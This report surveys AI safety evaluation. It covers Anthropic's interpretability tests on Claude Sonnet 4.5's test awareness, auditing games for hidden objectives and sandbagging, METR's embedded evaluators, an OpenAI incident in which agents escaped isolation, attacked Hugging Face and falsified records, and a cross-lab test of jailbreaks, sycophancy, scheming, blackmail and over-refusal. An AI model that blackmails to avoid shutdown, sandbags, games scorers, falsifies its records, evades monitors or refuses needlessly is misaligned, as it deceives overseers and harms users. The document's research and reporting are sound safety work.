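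Some features had weakened too, including one for mystical and often harmful AI characters. Anthropic took that as a sign that the model had actually improved.

A second technique exaggerated the difference between two models. Let *n* be the score that Sonnet 4.5 gives to a possible next word and *o* the score that Sonnet 4 gives it. The exaggerated model uses

*n* + *α*(*n* − *o*).

An *α* of 0 gives Sonnet 4.5, −1 gives Sonnet 4, and 1 doubles the difference between them. The exaggerated model mentioned being tested more often and sooner, sometimes in scenarios where Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned it at all. This suggests that Sonnet 4.5 already had some tendency to do this.

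To find out whether recognition affected behaviour, the researchers interfered with it. They chose 14 directions in the activations that seemed related to evaluation awareness. Ten were features, including the four above and others for ideas like living in a simulation. They made the other four by subtracting one set of activations from another, such as those for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario". They then pushed the model's activations in the opposite directions while it read and wrote, which made the situation seem more real to it.

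| Test | Suspicion voiced normally | Misaligned actions normally | Misaligned actions under suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Suppressing each direction reduced the suspicion the model voiced on the honeypots, but only some of the suppressions led to misconduct. In one scenario, the model works for a company whose confidential techniques it has been sharing with students, and it learns that a compliance scan will soon expose this. The model normally refused to delete the incriminating files, but with one direction suppressed, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Its normal answer hadn't mentioned a test, which suggests that the model had recognized the test without saying so, and that this had been helping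 to keep it honest.

To check whether any strong interference makes a model misbehave, the researchers suppressed ten random features on the honeypots, and this produced no misaligned actions. A direction might still affect some of the model's ethical behaviour as well as its recognition of tests. Anthropic thought this unlikely, because neither the features nor the sentence pairs referred to good or bad conduct, but couldn't rule it out. The researchers had also adjusted the strength of the interference by hand to get the largest effect that didn't garble the output.

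They therefore also looked at natural behaviour. Across 1,000 honeypot responses from an earlier version of the model, the four features predicted which responses would be misaligned better than chance, but only weakly. Overall, there is good evidence that recognition improved the model's behaviour, but the size of the improvement is much less certain, because suppression puts the model in a state that it never enters by itself.

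Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained some but not all of the model's improvement. Even in the worst case, the suppressed model misbehaved less on the honeypots than an unmodified Sonnet 4, which misbehaved about 11% of the time. The gap was much wider in research sabotage, where Sonnet 4 misbehaved in more than 40% of cases. The suppressed model mostly went along with harmful instructions rather than pursuing its own aims. Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to fool its evaluators, and suggested that recognising a test might simply bring its ethical principles to mind.

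That explanation is less alarming than deception, but either way the tests make the model look safer than it is. Anthropic also relied on evidence from ordinary work. It had monitored about 10% of the model's actions while its staff used early versions for programming, and found no more worrying behaviour than with previous models. This evidence helps, but programming work rarely gives the model an opportunity for harmful actions such as blackmail.

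Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, calling it very likely one of the most trustworthy systems yet. The company recommended making checks of a model's internals a standard part of testing before release.

### A second method, and newer models

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested Sonnet 4.5 again with a different tool. Their *Jacobian lens* translates a model's activations into words that the model is disposed to say, now or later. If *h* is the list of activations at one layer, the lens gives every word in the model's vocabulary a score, which apart from some rescaling is

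*U* × *J* × *h*.

Here *J* is a table of how much a small change in each activation changes the final layer, and *U* turns the final layer into scores for words. The researchers averaged *J* over a thousand texts, so a high score means the activation generally makes the word more likely, whatever the model is writing.

They applied the lens to a scenario in which the model, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the words "fake" and "fictional" scored highly, as did "leverage" while the model read about the affair.

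The researchers then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments of the first kind, such as "simulation" and "mock". The share of responses in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%. Attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13, or 7%. This result is close to the worst on the honeypots in 2025, although the researchers chose the directions differently. But it comes from six versions of a single scenario, and the model still declined in the other 93% of runs, usually because it judged blackmail to be wrong.

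The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single word or fragment, and the patterns it reads account for less than a tenth of the activity inside the model, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026). Gurnee and colleagues accept that a misaligned behaviour could become so practised that it bypasses these patterns altogether. A reading with no signs of misalignment therefore doesn't show that a model is aligned. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduced a small example of the technique on an open model, which is a useful check on the lens but doesn't test the blackmail result.

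They also used the lens on transcripts from the pre-release audit of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. In one case, the model was asked to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. As it wrote the false values, the lens showed "manipulation". An auditor could have caught this from the edit alone, but the lens result made an innocent mistake less likely.

Nine months after Anthropic called more realistic tests an urgent need, its models were noticing tests more often. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model voiced evaluation awareness significantly more than earlier models. Its internal representations also seemed to largely distinguish evaluations from real use. The effects on its behaviour have been modest so far.

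### Audits where someone knows the answer

Nobody knows how Sonnet 4.5 would behave in every real situation, so we can't check whether Anthropic's assessment is right. One way around this is to build a model with a known fault and see whether auditors can find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model false beliefs about *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One such belief was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to satisfy these supposed preferences while concealing that it was doing so.

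Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its training data and its weights (the numbers that make up the network), and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, as a customer can, and did not find it. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective.

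The result is good evidence that auditors need more than a customer's access. It is weaker evidence that interpretability helps, because the winning teams had the training data as well as the model's internals, and four teams are too few to separate the effects of the two.

Gurnee and colleagues later applied their lens to this model. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared near the top of its readings even when the model was asked to multiply 17 by 23. They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. The lens also worked on a model that had learned in training to write sabotaged code. Its readings included "secretly" and "fraud" on ordinary programming requests, before the model had written anything suspicious. In both cases the researchers already knew the fault, so they could choose which words to count. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would have to guess which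 of its many readings mattered.

A stricter experiment, on sandbagging, turned out much worse for the auditors. Apollo had found Sonnet 4.5 deliberately underperforming when it had reason to think that a high score would lead developers to remove the ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a project by researchers at AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, set a red team against a blue team. The red team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests. The blue team had to identify those two.

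In the first round, the blue team had 160 hours of staff time and could study the models' answers, vary the prompts and use *probes*, simple detectors for signs of deception in the activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and accusing all three honest models. In the second round, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. It got two of the five right, the same score it would have got by accusing every model.

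Models trained to hide an ability can therefore pass for honest ones, even when skilled evaluators are looking for them. The probes correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers, but they also raised false alarms, and the blue team found the readings hard to trust.

When the evaluators trained each sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a question from the test, every one performed at its full ability. Some honest models also improved, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. But someone measuring a dangerous ability doesn't need that proof, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging before they measure a model's abilities.

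It is unclear how broadly the remedy works. The red team built the underperformance into versions of one open model, Llama 3.3. This kind of underperformance may be easier to remove than sandbagging that a model arrives at by reasoning about its own goals. The tests also had clear right answers, so evaluators could easily write a correct example, which would be harder for a long, open-ended task.

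### Whether evaluation is alignment research

The commenter who in 2022 classed evaluations mostly as technical alignment research expected the best ones to use interpretability and fine-tuning. That was a good prediction for alignment evaluations. The honeypots alone would have shown no misconduct by Sonnet 4.5 in 100 scenarios. To learn that this result was partly misleading, Anthropic needed sparse autoencoders, a way of steering the model and a theory of how the test could fail. The theory was that the model might behave better because it recognised a test, without saying so.

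Gurnee and colleagues also used what they had learned from the lens to design a training method for alignment. They took partly finished tasks, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop and reflect, and trained it to answer with relevant ethical principles. Afterwards the model behaved better even without interruptions. When the researchers removed the words for those principles from its activations, most of the improvement disappeared. One team developed both the lens and the training method from the same discovery, so it would be artificial to class the lens as evaluation and the training method as alignment research.

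This weakens the argument about what people give up when they leave alignment research to buy time. The arithmetic is based on the assumption that they stop contributing to alignment, but someone who studies how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour still contributes, whatever her job title. However, this work draws on the same small group of people as alignment research.

Capability evaluations such as METR's, by contrast, need hardly any theory of alignment. Even when a model might be sandbagging, they may not always depend on alignment research. If training on one correct example brings out the model's full ability, the evaluator needs permission to train the model and some skill in elicitation, but no theory of why it was holding back. But if this training fails on models that sandbag because of their own goals, capability evaluators will also need the harder alignment research.

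Anthropic's own assessment shows most clearly that evaluation needs more than research. The company trained Sonnet 4.5, designed most of the tests, used another Claude model as auditor and grader, and interpreted the results. It took some precautions against bias. For example, in a smaller comparison it used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as auditors and graders, and Sonnet 4.5 still came out slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. But Anthropic would have had the same interest in a good result even with perfect interpretability tools.

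Independence also matters because a model can learn to do well on a familiar type of scenario without becoming equally safe elsewhere. The honeypots closely resembled scenarios that Anthropic had used in training. Evaluators guard against such familiarity by keeping their scenarios away from the people who train the model. Researchers who want to improve the model have the opposite incentive, because they would like to train on scenarios that reveal its faults.

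An independent evaluator still needs enough time and access. AISI received its version of Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September, and Anthropic published the system card before the end of the month, so AISI had about a week at most. In the experiment by Marks and colleagues, the team that failed could see only the model's replies. Evaluators get more time and deeper access if a lab agrees, as Anthropic did when METR's staff later worked inside the company, or if a law requires it.

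Evaluators also need standards. The share of cases in which Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion ranged from 10% to 100% depending on the test. There is no agreement on when a test becomes too recognisable to count, or on how to treat a model that behaves perfectly by default but commits blackmail in 7% of runs under suppression. Research can make both numbers more accurate, but somebody still has to decide which numbers should delay a release, preferably before the lab has a finished model it wants to sell.

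Anthropic based its formal choice of safeguards for Sonnet 4.5 on capability tests, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The work on the model's internals changed what Anthropic believed about its alignment tests and what it recommended for future ones. There is no sign that this work changed the release date. That may have been the right decision, since the model did better than its predecessors even under suppression. But the company that built the model decided what to do with the evaluators' evidence.

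## METR's evaluators inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working inside the company, with access close to what its own staff have. Embedded evaluators like these work for an outside organisation and assess how the company builds, uses and monitors its models, as well as how the finished models behave.

A test of a finished model covers one system, usually in the last weeks before release. It can't show what went wrong in training, what unreleased models are doing on the lab's own computers or whether anyone would notice if they misbehaved. METR had argued since January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public release, and it began to assess the companies themselves. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. In March a METR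 staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring such agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research, and concluded that the company hadn't adequately supported it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. These faults were in the company's reasoning, so testing a model could not have revealed them.

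### The terms of the arrangement

The six evaluators have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. That could matter as much as the access to systems, because people often have doubts they never write down.

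METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without prior approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, privileged information and certain architectural details. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can object publicly without revealing the redacted material.

Suppose METR concludes that a monitoring system misses some kind of misconduct, and the proof depends on how the model is built. Anthropic could remove the proof, but METR could still publish the conclusion and tell readers that important evidence is missing. Readers would have to take METR's word, but they would know there was a dispute.

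Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly defined investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; the evaluator can publicly challenge redactions |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier so far. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing what Anthropic wrote about chemical and biological weapons in its August risk report. Anthropic can withhold a first-tier evaluator's unwelcome conclusions from the public, so "independently evaluated" means much less in that tier than it does for METR.

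METR negotiated its terms. CNA reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared revealing trade secrets, and that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had published proposals that included private interviews with staff and disclosure of the limits on access.

It is too early to judge the results. On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two more sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings and one on automated research. But METR had already been reviewing such reports for a year, and in its list of updates up to 23 November it doesn't describe either review as the embedded team's work.

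### What three investigators learned about the Hugging Face attack

A shorter visit to OpenAI provides better evidence of what access can achieve. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

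The evaluators had seven questions to answer: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what happened and in what order, whether the test itself contributed, whether the agents worked together, how they reasoned, and whether they tried to hide what they were doing.

OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents. The transcripts included the raw *chain of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it acts.

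The investigators concluded that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had found a way to communicate through a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks because of faults in the test, and were looking for a way to cheat the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents recognised that this went beyond their assigned tasks and did it anyway. Some also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, because they wrongly believed the scorer would read those records. The investigators found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts.

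Someone outside OpenAI might have reconstructed the break-in from Hugging Face's records, but could hardly have learned why the agents did it without seeing their chain of thought. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI said it had never intended to release, so an evaluator who tested only OpenAI's products would not have encountered that model.

The visit was planned to last two days. OpenAI invited the investigators back after they questioned how it had compiled the data, and again after they pointed out gaps in the data. On the third visit, they discovered that a term they had taken for a phase of one of the agents' projects was an agent's name. They also checked whether the new data was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of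 the agents' activity on the board. An evaluator who receives a single batch of files with no way to ask for more can't correct mistakes this way.

Even so, the investigators couldn't read most of the material they had. They gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. These assistants made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an assistant didn't make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. The investigators couldn't rule out that the assistants had lied to them.

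This kind of evaluation therefore depends on alignment research. Evaluators need AI assistants they can trust to report misconduct by other AI systems. They also need models whose written reasoning is accurate, as METR did when it checked GPT-5 for sandbagging.

The investigators couldn't establish why OpenAI's training had produced agents that behaved this way. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might have contributed. The agreed scope excluded that possibility, OpenAI's planned remedies, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR had proposed in July that outside investigators try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. That is a good reason to have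 evaluators inside a developer before something goes wrong.

### How far OpenAI has kept its pledge

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to its systems. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a similar, earlier pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August, in which METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring agents. The researchers found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

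*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes agreements with four organisations that OpenAI announced on 16 November. Six people from Apollo Research will work within OpenAI for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR will have access to versions of the model saved at different stages of training and to records of what the model did, and can set its own priorities within that run.

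Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Goodfire will use interpretability to monitor training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's work sounded a lot like contract work.

All this is valuable, and METR's assessment of the training run may help answer the question that the Hugging Face investigation had to leave open. But the evaluators have much less freedom than employees do. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees.

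If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an unapproved employee who thinks a safety claim is false can't raise it with Apollo in private. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, which protects readers from rumours. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

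OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships and that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September. Mowshowitz thought the programme might well satisfy the accord, but not Altman's promise. He was right about the promise, since hardly anyone would call it ordinary employment when evaluators have a list of approved colleagues and no access to internal messages.

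"Employee-like" is a fairer description of METR's position at Anthropic, although some Anthropic employees can see the model architecture and METR can't. METR can also publish criticism of the company without permission, which employees normally can't do.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Between Altman's promise and the November announcement, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety and alignment. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR and Redwood. The third, Jasmine Wang, had supported a campaign to slow frontier AI development.

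KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports both accounts of why the three were fired. OpenAI said each of them had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denied firing anyone for raising concerns. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the alleged misconduct included sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

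Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied sharing any intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

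OpenAI hasn't published evidence that would settle the matter. Wang's case fits OpenAI's statement that the complaints went beyond contact with evaluators, but that doesn't show she did anything wrong. Korbak's case is harder to judge because his job was to give outsiders information, and only someone who knew exactly what he was allowed to share could tell whether he shared too much.

Whoever is right, employees who saw a colleague lose his job over his contact with METR have a reason to say less to the next evaluator. A written rule about what staff may tell evaluators, with a named person to answer questions, would protect both employees and trade secrets. The three had also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. The November agreement suggests that it hasn't done so.

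### How independent METR can be

The labs have little financial leverage over METR because they give it computing credits but no cash. The Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 of these credits, less than 1% of the roughly $71 million in funding commitments METR raised in the six months to August 2026.

But philanthropy cannot secure access to a lab that doesn't want to give it. In a footnote to the Hugging Face findings, METR acknowledged that its work relies on strong relationships with companies. The investigators worried that a harsh account might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and this affected their judgment calls on drafting and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions. Their disclosure is to their credit, but it confirms that a lab can influence what evaluators write without paying them or vetoing anything.

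Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their evaluators, so a lab could favour lenient ones. Anthropic's choice of METR is some evidence that it doesn't, since it gave METR the deepest access five months after METR publicly rejected one of Anthropic's main safety arguments. Still, Anthropic entered the arrangement voluntarily and could presumably end it, and neither CNA nor UA.News mentions a fixed term or notice period.

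Anthropic compared the arrangement to the practice of stationing examiners permanently inside the largest banks, but METR lacks bank examiners' authority. Those examiners work for a regulator that has a legal right to be there and can order changes, and the bank can't choose them or send them away. METR does have one advantage: it can publish its findings, while bank examiners' reports are generally confidential.

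METR's team is also small by the standards of bank examination. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He noted that large banks get whole rotating teams of examiners, and expected METR's six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

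The 1,300 Hugging Face transcripts came from a single incident lasting about a week, and many ran to millions of *tokens*, the fragments of words that a model processes. If each had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one. Six people working full time would need more than five years to read them all.

Krell is right if an audit means checking everything. But six people can still choose a few important claims and test them thoroughly, as one person did in three weeks with Anthropic's monitoring system. To do that, they need to be free to choose what they examine. METR seems to have that freedom at Anthropic, while Apollo has only part of it at OpenAI.

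### Contracts, secrets and the duty to respond

Much of this work calls for negotiators and lawyers. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood carried out two projects at OpenAI under different terms. In the Hugging Face investigation, they could describe their terms and tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important. In the test of the monitoring system, they couldn't independently disclose the redactions, so readers of that report can't tell how much is missing, even though the people involved were just as skilled.

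Evaluators also have to keep secrets. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so each has to trust it not to pass anything to the other. An organisation that holds several labs' secrets is an attractive target for attackers, and it needs security staff as well as researchers. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its public systems. It believed they hadn't reached any sensitive information.

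Evaluators depend on the company to act on their findings. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this. At Anthropic, METR can publish a warning, but the terms Anthropic announced don't commit the company to delay a model or fix a fault in response.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed that the law require embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz supported the idea but doubted that legally required tests and audits would do much to constrain a company determined to evade them. A law could stop a lab from removing evaluators when it dislikes their conclusions, but legislators would still have to decide who must act on a bad finding, and how soon.

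## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Rival labs can also evaluate each other's models, as outside evaluators like METR do, and they already have the staff, the tests and experience with similar models. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own internal alignment tests on the other's models. On 27 August, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported Anthropic's results, and OpenAI (2025) published its own.

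This was a limited form of lab coordination. The companies traded information about each other's faults, but neither promised to delay a model.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. All six models were already on the market, and GPT-5 wasn't out yet. Each company used the other's API, the interface programmers use to send requests to a model. Each also relaxed some of its own safety filters that operate outside the model and would have blocked the tests. The results therefore describe the models themselves, and ChatGPT or the Claude app might behave better.

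### What each company found

To test for misuse, Anthropic used an automated auditor and grader, like those it later used on Sonnet 4.5, to run about 1,250 long conversations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with making bombs, planning terrorist attacks and shopping for nuclear materials. The test gave them instructions that encouraged cooperation, and a direct request was then usually enough. Opus 4 resisted more but still did many of the same things, while o3 and Sonnet 4 were more cautious.

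OpenAI tested the models' resistance to misuse with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways. The Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models resisted most of these prompts, though the Claude models scored slightly lower. The Claude models were most vulnerable to questions in the past tense. When OpenAI asked which tactics for promoting racism had worked in the past, for example, both Claude models listed some.

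Anthropic found some sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, in all six models, though it was less of a problem in o3. In the worst cases, a model first urged a simulated user with delusions to seek help, then began to encourage the delusions a few messages later. This pattern was especially common in GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's own Opus 4. But in one conversation, o3 also supported a cancer patient's increasingly implausible belief that an oncologist was poisoning them. Anthropic warned that only clear differences between the models' sycophancy scores were meaningful, because the scores depended on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 scenarios.

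OpenAI tested for deception with 13 scenarios that it had designed with Apollo Research, running each 100 times. In one, an agent can get access to a restricted tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it, and then finds that using it would produce a much better result. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of scheming. Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned first, and o4-mini was about as bad. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports an average rate below 25% for every model.

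Such an average doesn't show whether a model schemes in many scenarios or only a few. A model that schemes every time in one scenario and never in the other 12 averages about 8%, and so does a model that schemes 8% of the time in all 13. OpenAI therefore also counted the scenarios in which each model never schemed.

OpenAI also read the models' reasoning. When o3 planned to lie, its reasoning usually included the plan explicitly, but Opus 4 often avoided words associated with lying even when it went on to deceive. In one scenario, Opus 4 used a loophole to exceed its computing quota and, when confronted, planned an explanation that avoided admitting this. A monitor that looks for stated intentions to lie would therefore catch o3 more easily than Opus 4.

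Anthropic had less success in testing for deception. Its automated auditor often failed to set up the complicated scenarios correctly, so Bowman and colleagues reported no scores. In a separate scenario, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to modify the scenario for those two models, so the figures can't be compared with Claude's.

Each company found that the other's models sometimes refused too much. Anthropic's grader found clearly unnecessary refusals in about 4% of o3's conversations and less than 1% of Sonnet 4's. OpenAI asked factual questions with web search turned off, and the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of them. OpenAI's models answered nearly all of one set of short questions and gave more correct answers than the Claude models, but also many more false ones. The ratio of correct to false answers was about the same for o3 and the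 two Claude models.

Which behaviour is better depends on how much harm a false answer does. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right. If it answers 30 questions out of 100, it gets 12 right and 18 wrong, and if it answers them all, it gets 40 right and 60 wrong. If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, the cautious model does better, scoring −6 while the model that always answers scores −20. If a wrong answer loses only half a point, the cautious model scores 3 and the model that always answers does better, with 10.

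### Why the results can't rank the companies

Both companies warned against precise comparisons, partly because each knew its own models much better. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude. In most tests, Anthropic described tools to the models in plain text instead of using the mechanism OpenAI provides. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with the tools in about 6% of conversations. Such mistakes can make a model look safer than it is, because they limit the harm it can do with the tools.

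The same problem affected a test of whether models can carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing. The Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, but Anthropic attributed most of the difference to its software, which discarded the OpenAI models' hidden reasoning between steps.

OpenAI's tests had a different bias, because OpenAI had developed almost all its deception scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller reasoning models. Claude might have weaknesses that these scenarios don't expose, which would make it look better than it is.

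Automatic grading caused errors too. After checking many answers by hand, OpenAI concluded that most of the gap on jailbreaks between the Claude models and its own reasoning models came from grading errors. In one example, a landlord wanted help hiding his discrimination against disabled tenants. Opus 4 told him to choose tenants by lawful criteria such as credit history, and the grader marked this as a failure. OpenAI also noted that the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested.

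Both companies published results unflattering to themselves, which makes the reports more believable. Anthropic wrote that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models. OpenAI wrote that Claude was the best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them.

### What the exchange required

The exchange depended first on a few people who were willing to work together. Bowman and colleagues thank Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo and three OpenAI employees, including co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, for making it possible. But according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI and Anthropic team up for joint AI safety study* (2025), Anthropic later cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, alleging that the team was using it to improve competing products. Zaremba said the two matters were unrelated. Nicholas Carlini, one of the Anthropic researchers, wanted OpenAI's safety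 researchers to keep their access.

The companies also needed terms that let a competitor send harmful requests with some filters relaxed. A competitor with this access could learn how to defeat the model's safeguards or train a cheaper imitation on its answers, which is called distillation. The companies also had to agree on publication. They showed each other their results beforehand to avoid major misunderstandings, then published on the same day.

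Anyone with an API account could have sent prompts to all six models, but only the labs could relax the filters and run their unpublished tests. An outsider that a lab trusts may get more access than a rival lab does. OpenAI has given AISI model versions with some guardrails removed, prototypes of its safeguards and access to the reasoning of its safety monitors. Anthropic got nothing comparable in the exchange. AISI doesn't sell a competing product, which probably makes it easier to trust, but it also needed OpenAI's consent.

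Outsiders can still act as go-betweens, as Hobbhahn did, or build tests that every lab can use. Bowman and colleagues thought that releasing tests openly would reach more developers than exchanges between two labs. They expected these exchanges, which take a lot of organising, to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing. OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run, but thought shared software would make the next round easier.

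The work was alignment research. Anthropic's alignment scientists ran its side of the exchange with tools they had built to study their own models. This supports Shah's 2022 advice that people who want to help labs coordinate should join one, but it also means the work takes up alignment researchers' time.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Labs also share safety information through a permanent organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In June 2026, its director testified that its members were the four founders, Amazon and Meta (Meserole, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese labs are not members.

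In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement on sharing information. As the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains, the Forum spent the preceding year working with the companies' experts and lawyers on what it would cover and what legal protection it needed. Sharing is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt a model's training data
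- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to steal or manipulate a model
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, hacking, or a model's ability to act autonomously

By February 2026 members had shared collections of jailbreaks, details of security flaws and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate or dangerous work in biology and computer security. Its legal arrangements are meant to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. The Forum planned to try sharing information with non-member companies, starting with other frontier labs.

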